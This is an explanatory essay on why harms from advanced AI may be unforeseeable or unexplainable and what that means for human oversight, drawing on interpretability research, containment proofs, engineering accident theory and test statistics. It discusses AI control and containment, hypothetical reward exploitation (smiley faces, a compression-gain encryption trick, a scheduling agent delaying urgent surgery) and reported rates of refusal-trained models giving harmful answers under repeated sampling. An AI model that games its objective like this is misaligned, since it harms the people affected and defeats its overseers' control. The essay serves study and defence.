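# Unforeseeable and unexplainable harms from advanced AI, and what they mean for human oversight

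## What makes a harm unforeseeable or unexplainable

AI systems sometimes cause harm that nobody involved foresaw, and sometimes investigators cannot find the cause. Designers, who build and train a system, and overseers, who watch it, stop it, or work out afterwards what it did, face both problems. Courts want to know whether somebody should have anticipated an injury, and regulators want to know why it happened. But evidence that nobody foresaw a harm or has explained it does not establish that nobody could have foreseen it or could explain it.

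### Where a model's behaviour comes from

When ordinary software does something strange, somebody can usually find the line of code responsible, because a programmer wrote the instructions. A modern AI model's behaviour depends instead on numerical weights that nobody picks individually. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers start with a network of simple processing units, where each connection between units has a weight that represents its strength. In a stage called pre-training, they feed billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the network, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

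Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well on a reward signal more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check on maths or code. Developers choose the signal without choosing which habits will earn a high score.

Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the model answers or acts. Developers increasingly turn models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser or a computer interface, which lets them take a series of actions towards a goal with much less human help. An agent can mistakenly cancel a booking or delete a file, as well as write a wrong sentence that someone may or may not believe.

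Designers can read every number in a model and still not know what it will do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of its research, that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us". Its researchers looked inside a Claude model while it wrote a rhyming couplet. Although they had complete access to the model, they set out to show that it did not plan ahead and found that it did. Candidate rhymes were already active inside the network before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

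### Unexpected and unforeseeable

A harm is unexpected if the designers and overseers did not predict it, which an investigator can establish by asking them or reading their emails. A harm is unforeseeable if no diligent method available at the time would have predicted it at a stated level of detail. Asking people what they predicted cannot establish this, because it depends on what the available methods would have predicted.

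Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, classified a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on press reports. An AI failure (an error, a malfunction, declining performance or biased output) contributed to the harm in 89 of them. She describes such failures as generally unexpected by developers, deployers and users alike, but warns that harms without clear intent range from the truly unforeseeable to "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm".

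One of her cases was close to reckless, or at least careless. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its result was wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. They clearly didn't expect the error, but a random sample of twenty cases would have had a better than 98% chance of including at least one wrong result, and anyone who knew the rules could have checked that many by hand.

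Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on the harm itself, who is asked, what they knew, how much effort they could put into predicting it, and how specifically the harm is described.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital puts an agent in charge of its operating-theatre list. Its designers trained it with a reward for keeping the theatres full. The agent postpones an urgent bowel operation by a day, and the patient suffers lasting injury. Investigators find that a nurse had typed "repeat bloods pending" in the patient's notes, so the agent treated the patient as not ready and gave her slot to two routine cases. It sent its message about the change to a surgeon who had already left the hospital.

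Could anyone have foreseen this? Here are three descriptions of the same event:

- The agent will at some point delay treatment that a patient urgently needs.
- The agent will postpone urgent patients whose notes mention an outstanding test.
- On this Thursday, this note, these two routine cases and this abandoned inbox will together delay this woman's operation.

Any theatre manager could have predicted the top one without reading the technical documentation. The middle one is harder to predict, but a team might well have found it by making up a few hundred patients, varying their notes and checking the resulting lists. No realistic method would have produced the bottom one. A designer who says the event was unforeseeable is right only about the pathway, meaning the exact chain of events, because the type of harm was foreseeable. Hoffmann uses the term "chain of harm" for the series of events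 linking a system's deployment to the damage.

The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021), which argues that people must expect unforeseeable consequences wherever nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet. In the paper's example, the designers of a self-driving car for Canadian roads will train it to recognise moose and bears but probably won't think of a peacock, which one of the three authors once met on an English country lane. The designers can foresee that the car will eventually meet an animal missing from its training data, but not which animal it will be or what the car will do.

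The other conditions also matter in the hospital example. A theatre nurse knows that half the notes on the ward mention a pending test and that most of these tests don't hold anything up. A designer knows that the agent is rewarded for keeping theatres full. Only someone who knows both can easily predict the bad outcome. Outsiders usually know even less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard most of the advanced models, and a hospital that buys an agent might never learn about the reward.

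### A test for foreseeability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes prediction of AI systems' successes and failures as a research field of its own, puts much of this into mathematics. In its simplest form, and in lighter notation than the paper's own, the unpredictability $U_b$ of a system is

$$U_b=\min_{f\in F_b}\ \text{average of}\ S\big(f(i,s,u),\,v\big)$$

Here $i$ is a task, $s$ is the AI system and $u$ is the user, and the average is taken over the situations in which the three occur together. $v$ is how well things turn out, such as whether the result is correct or safe. $F_b$ is the set of predictors that someone can build within a budget $b$ of data, time and computing, and each predictor $f$ assigns probabilities to the possible results. $S$ is a penalty for bad predictions. The formula measures how wrong the best predictor within the budget still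 is on average.

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. A simple formula predicts one system's failures well using only how winding the road is. For another, fog alone is enough. Predicting the failures of two more requires both facts, and for the last two even both don't seem to help. A buyer who looked only at the average success rate would think all six equally risky.

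More computation can't remove all forecasting error, though. Suppose an outcome is random, like a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A perfect forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.7 every time and still has an average squared error of $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. This matters for AI because models can produce different outputs from identical inputs. But even though the forecaster can't predict a single toss, they know that tails will come up over many tosses, and about how often. This is again the difference between foreseeing a harm's pathway and foreseeing its type.

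Even a simple method can predict many failures that might surprise a user. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which four versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, tidied up messy data. Researchers trained a small separate program to estimate in advance whether GPT-3 would succeed at each item. By skipping items with an estimated chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

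Under the paper's corresponding test for liability, a harm is foreseeable if it was predictable "by any available and conceivable diligent method", whether or not the system or its designers predicted it. Not having looked is therefore no excuse. If a method only had to be conceivable, almost nothing would be unforeseeable, because someone could always conceivably have run the right simulation by luck. The test therefore depends mostly on the word "available", which limits it to what people could really have done at the time. The paper also doesn't state the level of detail at which a harm must be predictable, and the hospital case shows that without one, the same event can count as both foreseeable and unforeseeable.

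### Unexplained and unexplainable

A failure is unexplained if nobody has found its cause yet, which a later discovery can change. It is unexplainable if no account of it could be both accurate and understandable to people, however much data and time they had. Lost records don't make a failure unexplainable in this sense. If the hospital had wiped its logs, perhaps nobody would ever learn why the operation was moved, but the reason would still have been one that people could understand.

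Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system can never have an explanation that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight is just a copy of the network. One that gives only the top two facts is readable, but it leaves out 98 others that also counted, and the decision might have been different based on those two alone.

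He supports this with a counting argument. He treats an explanation as a kind of lossless compression, because it must be shorter than the full model while keeping everything relevant. But there are $2^N$ strings of $N$ binary digits and only $2^N-1$ shorter ones, so no method can shorten them all without losing something. He concludes that some decisions must be unexplainable. He also describes incomprehensibility, meaning that even an exact explanation may be too long or too complex for any human to understand completely.

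The counting argument is mathematically sound, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, not that a particular decision, such as the one to move a bowel operation, is among them. Requiring an explanation to be 100% accurate is also a very odd standard, since no explanation of a car crash has ever met it. The hospital's investigators need to know what would have had to be different for the operation to go ahead on Thursday, not what every weight contributed. Yampolskiy's worry applies only if the decision depended on thousands of tiny things at once and no shorter description still gets the outcome right. That could happen, but the counting argument doesn't show that it does.

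*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), a newer result with a similar scope, presents a "quadrilemma", four desirable conditions that cannot all hold together. Two of them are that people can interpret the explanation and that it is completely faithful to the AI. Complete faithfulness here means that the explanation describes the system's whole behaviour and distinguishes it from every other AI system. The paper concludes that existing methods are right not to aim for this. The result does not rule out an accurate explanation of a single failure, which is a much less demanding goal.

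"Understandable" also needs defining. Reed and colleagues point out that an explanation that satisfies an AI developer may mean nothing to the user, for whom the system remains a black box. They think explanations after the event are often possible, though perhaps only a few highly qualified people will properly follow them. It seems reasonable to call a failure explainable if a few specialists can follow and check the account of it, even if a jury would struggle to.

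### Four questions an explanation may answer

People who ask for an explanation may want to know what happened, what reasoning the system stated, which internal computation produced the act, or what in training made the act likely. An example from Anthropic's research shows how these differ. A model added 36 and 59 and got 95. When asked how, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Inside the network, however, the researchers found that one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two then combined. Anthropic suggests that during training the model learned to explain sums from text that people had written but had to find its own way of doing them, though this is a plausible guess, not a finding.

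An investigator who relied only on the model's stated reasoning would have had a clear and sensible but wrong account of the computation. Examining the model's internals also has limits. The method captured only a fraction of what the model computed, even on short prompts, and researchers needed a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of tens of words. A theatre agent processes far more text than that before it moves a patient.

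Not everyone needs all four answers. Reed and colleagues imagine an explanation for a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. The software first rated the shape in the road as probably a plastic bag (probability 0.82) and did not slow down. As more sensor data came in, it rated the shape as probably a person (0.91) and braked too late. This explanation covers what happened and some of the internal computation, but not training. It may be enough for a court comparing the car with a careful driver, but an engineer trying to prevent another collision would want to know why the software first took the person for a bag. Calling a failure "unexplained" is therefore not very informative unless one also says which of the four answers is missing.

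A good explanation also does not guarantee foresight. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a classifier that attaches the same label to everything. Its behavior is easy to explain, but predicting which of its answers will be wrong requires solving the original classification problem. Conversely, a designer may know a system's error rate precisely without knowing why it made any particular error. Errors can therefore be predictable, explainable, both or neither.

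| | Explainable | Not explainable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The Arkansas care-hours errors that Hoffmann describes: a hand check could have found them, and scrutiny in court did | A possible case: a system errs at a known rate, but no short and accurate account exists of why it made one particular error |
| **Not foreseeable** | The exact pathway in the invented hospital, which nobody could have predicted and which the records later made plain | Neither foreseeable nor explainable |

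The open question is whether anything belongs in the bottom right-hand cell.

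## Arguments that a more capable system cannot be predicted

Several writers argue that some AI behaviour is impossible to foresee, even in principle. Some of their arguments start from the gap in ability between a system and the people watching it. Others come from the mathematics of computation and apply to simple programs as well as capable ones.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take towards its objectives, even if they know what those objectives are. His proof concerns superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person:

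1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition nobody is as smart as a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

This argument shows at most that the person will get some decisions wrong, because the contradiction arises only if they predict every one correctly. It does not rule out someone correctly predicting 999 decisions in every 1,000.

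The argument also assumes that people predict by unaided thought. Suppose an engineer runs an exact copy of a chess program on the current position, with the same settings and random numbers, and reads its move before the original plays. She can predict every move and play it herself without being a great chess player. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is doing the predicting. That is true, but the engineer can run the copy, so the moves are foreseeable.

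Even without a copy, predicting an act can be easier than working out what to do oneself. A junior doctor who has watched a consultant for a year may know which scan she will order for a certain kind of headache, but have no idea why it's the right one. He'll be much worse at predicting what she will do for a patient unlike any he has seen her treat. That fits Yampolskiy's remark that the limitation is most pronounced in novel domains.

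He concedes that unpredictability in his sense does not rule out statistical predictions that beat chance. He also accepts that people may learn to predict an overall outcome without predicting the steps, and his own examples are of this kind. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which move it would make on each turn, but they correctly predicted that it would play to win.

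He still concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion also requires some of the unpredicted acts to be dangerous. Deep Blue was safe even though its programmers could not predict its moves.

### Vingean uncertainty

The idea predates the proof. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to believe that humans would no longer be able to understand the world once such minds existed.

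Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote much of the online encyclopedia Arbital, developed a more modest version of the argument. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state in which people become less confident about a system's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The article rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

Suppose a weak chess player faces a strong engine playing White. If she has no idea which of the 20 legal opening moves it will choose, she can give each a probability of 5% and still strongly expect the engine to win. If her opponent were instead "RandomBlue", an imaginary program that picks each move at random using the probabilities she gives the engine's moves, her forecast of the next move would be the same, but she would expect to win.

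Strictly speaking, her beliefs are inconsistent. If she could multiply her probabilities through every possible continuation, she would give both opponents the same chance of winning. Nobody can do that much arithmetic, so she relies on what she knows about how the engine chooses its moves. She also uses this knowledge to interpret surprising moves. If the engine makes a bizarre move, it has probably found something good that she missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

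She can also predict that every move will be legal, but this prediction doesn't depend on the engine's skill, because the software enforces the rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes the related point that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

So the player is confident because she knows the engine's goal and what it is unable to do. People have tried to use both kinds of knowledge to make predictions about superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that a superintelligence's values would largely determine what the world became, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Physical laws set reliable but very loose limits, since an agent can wrongly cancel an operation without breaking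 any of them. People could predict much more with Bostrom's method, but only if they knew the system's actual goals.

### Unforeseen maxima

In chess, the engine's goal and its programmers' goal are the same. For most other work, designers have to write down something measurable that stands in for what they want. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets out how this can go wrong. Let $U$ be the score that the system maximises and $V$ be what the designers care about. The designers think through a set of options $\Pi_N$, find that option $\pi_1$ has the highest expected score, and see that it is also good by their own standards. But the system searches a different set, $\Pi_M$, which contains $\pi_1$ and also an option $\pi_0$ that nobody considered, such that

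$$E[U\mid\pi_0]>E[U\mid\pi_1]\quad\text{but}\quad E[V\mid\pi_0]\ll E[V\mid\pi_1].$$

In the standard illustration, designers ask an AI for smiles, expecting it to make people happy. It gets a higher score by instead turning all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces.

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing the data it senses, meaning how much shorter it learns to make its description of them. He expected this to motivate science and art. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The encrypted data would look like noise, which can't be compressed, until the AI received the key and could shrink them to almost nothing. The device could repeat this indefinitely,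 for a far larger gain than any science would bring.

Schmidhuber hadn't thought of this, but a member of his audience had, so it was foreseeable. Arbital lists unforeseen maxima among the foreseeable difficulties of building advanced AI. It proposes that designers miss them because people asked to imagine ways of reaching a goal automatically look for normal ways that they would like. This suggests asking somebody else to look for horrible ways of getting a high score.

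Finding and forbidding one bad option may not be enough, because the next-best option is often similar. If designers forbid the theatre agent to postpone urgent patients over pending tests, it may postpone them over missing consent forms instead, because that list now scores highest. Greater capability makes this worse by adding options. An agent that can also edit notes and send messages has more ways to fill the theatres than one that can only reorder a list. A harmful option may be unavailable to the agent throughout development and become available later.

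All of this assumes that the system searches widely for the highest score. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

### Strategies that people would not recognise

Schmidhuber could have understood the encryption trick as soon as he heard it. Yudkowsky calls a system cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. In the harder case, which he calls strongly uncontainable, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even when someone showed it to them.

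*Strong uncontainability*, another article in the series, illustrates this with a person from the 10th century who wonders how people in the 20th century might cool their houses. He might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but he would not suggest an air conditioner. Even a complete blueprint wouldn't help him, because he doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Overseers in his position would gain little from reading a system's plans before approving them.

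He could still predict that the house would get cooler, but not what the side effects would be. For much of the 20th century, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons as coolants, and these chemicals damaged the ozone layer. A person who has never heard of ozone can't foresee even the type of harm, except in terms as vague as "something bad may happen to the air". This makes strong uncontainability a more serious threat to foresight than Yampolskiy's proof, which concerns only specific decisions.

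The article gives two reasons to expect uncontainability. Some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and poorly understood, and earlier generations were wrong whenever they thought they knew all the important laws. But people know some domains very well. Even an extremely intelligent system should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. No system is uncontainable at noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, as long as the system can affect nothing beyond the game.

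The historical argument seems weaker than it first appears, because it compares societies a thousand years apart. Overseers are in the 10th-century position only if the system uses facts they don't know, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that. The example also doesn't show that anything is unexplainable, since a patient teacher could explain an air conditioner to the 10th-century visitor in an afternoon or two. The article leaves open whether a superintelligence might have methods it could never explain to people, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

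A system that is less competent than people overall can also surprise them by searching among options that people handle badly, as the Arbital version of the 2015 article points out. The theatre agent and many anecdotes about algorithms doing strange things fit this description.

### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

Another group of arguments doesn't depend on intelligence. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem doesn't cover structural facts, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone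 can check by counting.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer it for every program and input. The argument then goes:

1. Suppose an algorithm called Harm can always tell whether a program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
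2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and, if $T$ ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ stops.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The paper extends its argument from programs in general to AI by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Checking the superintelligence would then mean checking every program, which no single algorithm can do.

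The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that every checker fails on some program. The same program need not defeat every checker. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers have also proved much more useful properties, such as that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

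CSER also objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, because designers could build a very capable system that does not. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

Limiting the running time removes the halting problem. If a program must stop within a million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps and look at the result. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs, the checker can try them all. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that designers build AI systems from operations they have already proved safe, and guarantee that the systems always stop.

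A finite check may still take far too long to carry out. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which is decidable because it is finite, but has around $10^{44}$ positions. The theatre agent has even more possible outputs. Using only 26 letters and a space, it could write $27^{100}$ different notes of 100 characters, or about $10^{143}$, which is too many to test. A proof can avoid testing every case by reasoning about the program's structure, just as a proof of Pythagoras' theorem doesn't require measuring every triangle, but nothing guarantees that a short proof exists. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and some of these may be about safety.

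Gumbau Mezquita also extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting guarantee. But designers can use a checker that approves a rewrite only when it finds a proof that the property will survive within, say, an hour, and rejects everything else. Neither Rice's theorem nor this extension rules out such a checker, because it doesn't have to recognise every safe rewrite. It would reject many harmless improvements, perhaps nearly all of them, which is a serious commercial cost.

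Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" are possible, and that people sensibly use smartphones every day without proof that their apps are safe. They doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to superintelligence. Their proof also assumes that "harm" has already been defined, but defining it is a more immediate difficulty. To prove that the theatre agent never harms a patient, somebody would need a mathematical definition of harm and an accurate model of the hospital, including which surgeons have gone home.

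### Irreducible and chaotic processes

Yampolskiy also cites computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for a property of programs whose complex behaviour nobody can predict without running them. Many calculations have a shortcut. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 999,999 additions, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives 500,000,500,000 at once. An irreducible process has no such formula, so a forecaster has to go through the steps.

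This limits how quickly anyone can predict but does not make prediction impossible. Someone with a faster computer or an earlier start can run a copy and get the answer in time. A rougher forecast may also need less computation. Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and found that irreducible processes can be predictable at a coarser scale. They built simplified versions that reproduced the large-scale behaviour and left out the small details.

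When predicting an AI agent by running a copy of it, knowing what inputs to give the copy is usually harder than running it. A hospital could run a copy of its agent on Wednesday night, but that would not reveal what a nurse will type on Thursday morning. In chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny errors in the starting information grow until they make the forecast useless. If an error doubles every hour, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about three hours and twenty minutes.

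The research group AI Impacts points out that chaos sharply limits how well any intelligence can make this kind of prediction, although statistics about the process may stay predictable. Chaos also weakens one part of the chess analogy. A superintelligence acting in a chaotic environment can't be sure what its actions will lead to, so its overseers should be less confident of the outcome than the weak player is of losing.

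### What foresight remains

The designers of the theatre agent could not have worked out Thursday's list in their heads, and they could not have used software to determine, for every conceivable scheduling agent, whether it was safe. But they could have foreseen that the agent might delay urgent patients, and they could have put a few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the list to stop it from moving anyone marked urgent without a doctor's approval. A proof that this code works would hold whatever the agent computed, just as a chess engine's moves are always legal however it chooses them. The code would not protect an urgent patient whom nobody had marked as urgent.

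The type of harm is difficult to predict in principle only when a system can act through mechanisms that its overseers know nothing about. A system that schedules surgery has little scope to do this, but one that invents new chemicals and can have them manufactured has much more.

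## What engineering analysis and testing cannot rule out

Designers who can't prove that a system is safe can still work out how its parts might fail and test it before release. Engineers have done both with aircraft and nuclear plants for decades, and serious accidents have happened anyway. The sociologists Charles Perrow and John Downer argue that some accidents are unavoidable even when everyone does their job properly.

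### Small faults in an unlucky combination

Large machines always have minor faults, such as stuck valves, blown fuses and tags hung in the wrong place. Engineers expect these faults and install backups, so a single fault rarely does much harm. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which several faults that would be trivial on their own combine to cause a disaster.

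Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a blocked water filter tripped the valves controlling the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then stuck, but a faulty indicator light showed that it had moved correctly. The operators couldn't work out the reactor's state in time to prevent a meltdown.

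Such accidents are more likely when a system has both complex interactions and tight coupling. In complex interactions, many parts affect each other in ways that people don't expect or can't see. In tight coupling, one event leads to the next so quickly and automatically that people have little chance to step in. A nuclear plant meets both conditions. An assembly line is tightly coupled, because one stoppage halts everything, but its steps follow a simple sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a crisis in one department takes a long time to reach another.

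Some invented numbers show why Perrow thinks accidents in such systems are inevitable. Suppose a plant has a billion possible combinations of small faults that would each cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring during the plant's lifetime. If the combinations are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^9}\approx 63\%.$$

The calculation shows how a type of harm can be likely even though every pathway to it is so improbable that an engineer who considered it alone would be right to dismiss it. It assumes the combinations are independent, but real ones share faults, and nobody knows the true numbers. Perrow uses "normal" to mean inevitable, not common, and he doesn't classify Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents.

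### A reasonable belief that was false

Downer argues that engineers can also fail to foresee an accident with a single cause, if they have misunderstood how something works. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet while flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight other people were seriously injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

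Engineers already knew that aluminium fuselages develop small cracks as the cabin stretches slightly each time it is pressurised. This did not worry them much, because they believed that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. They also relied on metal strips called tear straps, which were supposed to stop a crack spreading if it did break through, so that the skin would flap open around a small panel and release the air safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches.

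Boeing had good evidence for this. It pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number the section was designed for, and found no major cracks. It also drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. Boeing used blades because its engineers expected a broken engine blade to make the largest holes.

The early 737s had a manufacturing flaw, however. The glue between overlapping fuselage sheets did not always bond, so salt water could get in and corrode the metal, and the rivets had to carry loads meant for the glue. On Flight 243, small cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes and quickly joined into one crack too long for the tear straps to stop.

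The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, according to *Boeing 737-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Boeing's test had run long enough to cover that many flights, but it used a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry laboratory. The aircraft that failed was 19 years old and had always operated in warm, salty air.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a false belief that people had good reasons to hold. The general difficulty, according to *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019), is that any number of factors might affect a test's result, but testers can control only some of them and have to choose which ones using theories that may be wrong. Boeing's engineers thought fatigue depended mainly on the number of pressurisations, so they varied that and left out salt and bad glue.

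The two kinds of accident differ in what happens afterwards:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Ordinary faults that interact unexpectedly | A reasonable belief that is false |
| **Where it is more likely** | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| **Will it happen again in the same way?** | Probably not | Probably, until someone corrects the belief |
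| **What engineers learn** | Little about the individual parts | Something new about how the technology works |

After Flight 243, engineers revised their understanding of fatigue and paid more attention to how cracks grow. Regulators now require manufacturers to show through full-scale tests that widespread fatigue damage won't occur within an aircraft's design life. Investigators could learn this much partly because the aircraft had landed. When a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, investigators couldn't work out why, and a second Comet broke up that April. They eventually traced the problem to stress at the corners of the square windows.

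### Whether the Aloha accident was avoidable

The NTSB (1989), the federal board that investigates American air accidents, argued in a letter to Aloha that the airline should have found the damage because it had enough information to do so. Aloha knew that its aircraft made unusually many short flights in a corrosive climate. It had also found a 7.5-inch crack on another 737, along the same joint that later failed on Flight 243. Boeing first issued advice on inspecting these joints in 1972 and upgraded it to an alert in 1987.

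Five months before the accident, Aloha's inspectors checked a different joint on the aircraft and missed cracks about 0.09 to 0.13 inches long, although their equipment could reliably detect any crack over 0.08 inches. The FAA also bears some responsibility, because it had made inspection compulsory only for the pair of joints most likely to crack, although airlines had found cracks at others. A passenger boarding Flight 243 saw a crack in the fuselage but didn't mention it to the crew.

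So by 1987 people had enough evidence to foresee that an old 737 in Hawaii might suffer a serious failure at one of these joints. They could have inspected the joints without a correct theory of how cracks join up. But the false belief about tear straps contributed to the neglect. A special inspection programme for older aircraft left out the thin fuselage skin because engineers assumed it would flap open harmlessly and make any damage obvious.

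Downer accepts that people may interpret Aloha differently, but he thinks epistemic accidents must exist. He argues that some accidents result from false beliefs, and that even the best-supported beliefs are uncertain. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it is possible that a careful engineer would have doubted every belief that has caused an accident. But that would be a remarkable coincidence, and it is much more likely that reasonable mistakes cause some fatal accidents too.

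### How AI systems compare

Whether an AI system meets Perrow's two conditions depends a lot on what people connect it to. A model that drafts letters for a clerk is loosely coupled, however complicated it is internally, because the clerk can throw a bad letter away. The theatre agent is tightly coupled if its changes take effect immediately, and requiring a doctor to approve them first would loosen the coupling. The agent's imagined failure, in which several minor things combined to delay an operation, resembles a small normal accident.

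Downer's condition is innovation, which is harder to avoid. Aircraft manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials because they would have lost the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium ages. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, and what they learned about an old model may not apply to the new one. Because every copy of a model has the same weights, a false belief about the model can also cause the same accident in many places before anyone understands the first one.

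Boeing's engineers had a detailed theory of metal fatigue, though it failed under some conditions. AI designers have no comparable theory for predicting from a model's weights when the model will fail, so they depend more heavily on testing.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose designers run the theatre agent on $n$ independently chosen patient lists and it never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

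$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3%, and after 100,000 it is about 3 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the tests would have been more than 95%. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

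A rate below the bound can still produce a lot of failures. If a behaviour occurs once in a million uses, the chance that it never appears in 100,000 tests is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 90\%.$$

If a failure happens on average once in a million uses, people should expect it about 1,000 times in a billion uses. By the rule of three, designers would need roughly three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a chat model comply with a request that it should refuse. A million tests would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. Designers would need about 300 million tests for a 95% chance of finding one.

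Testing each request once may also miss failures, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered each request once, choosing the most likely next piece of text at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When it generated 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the model with the lowest figures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

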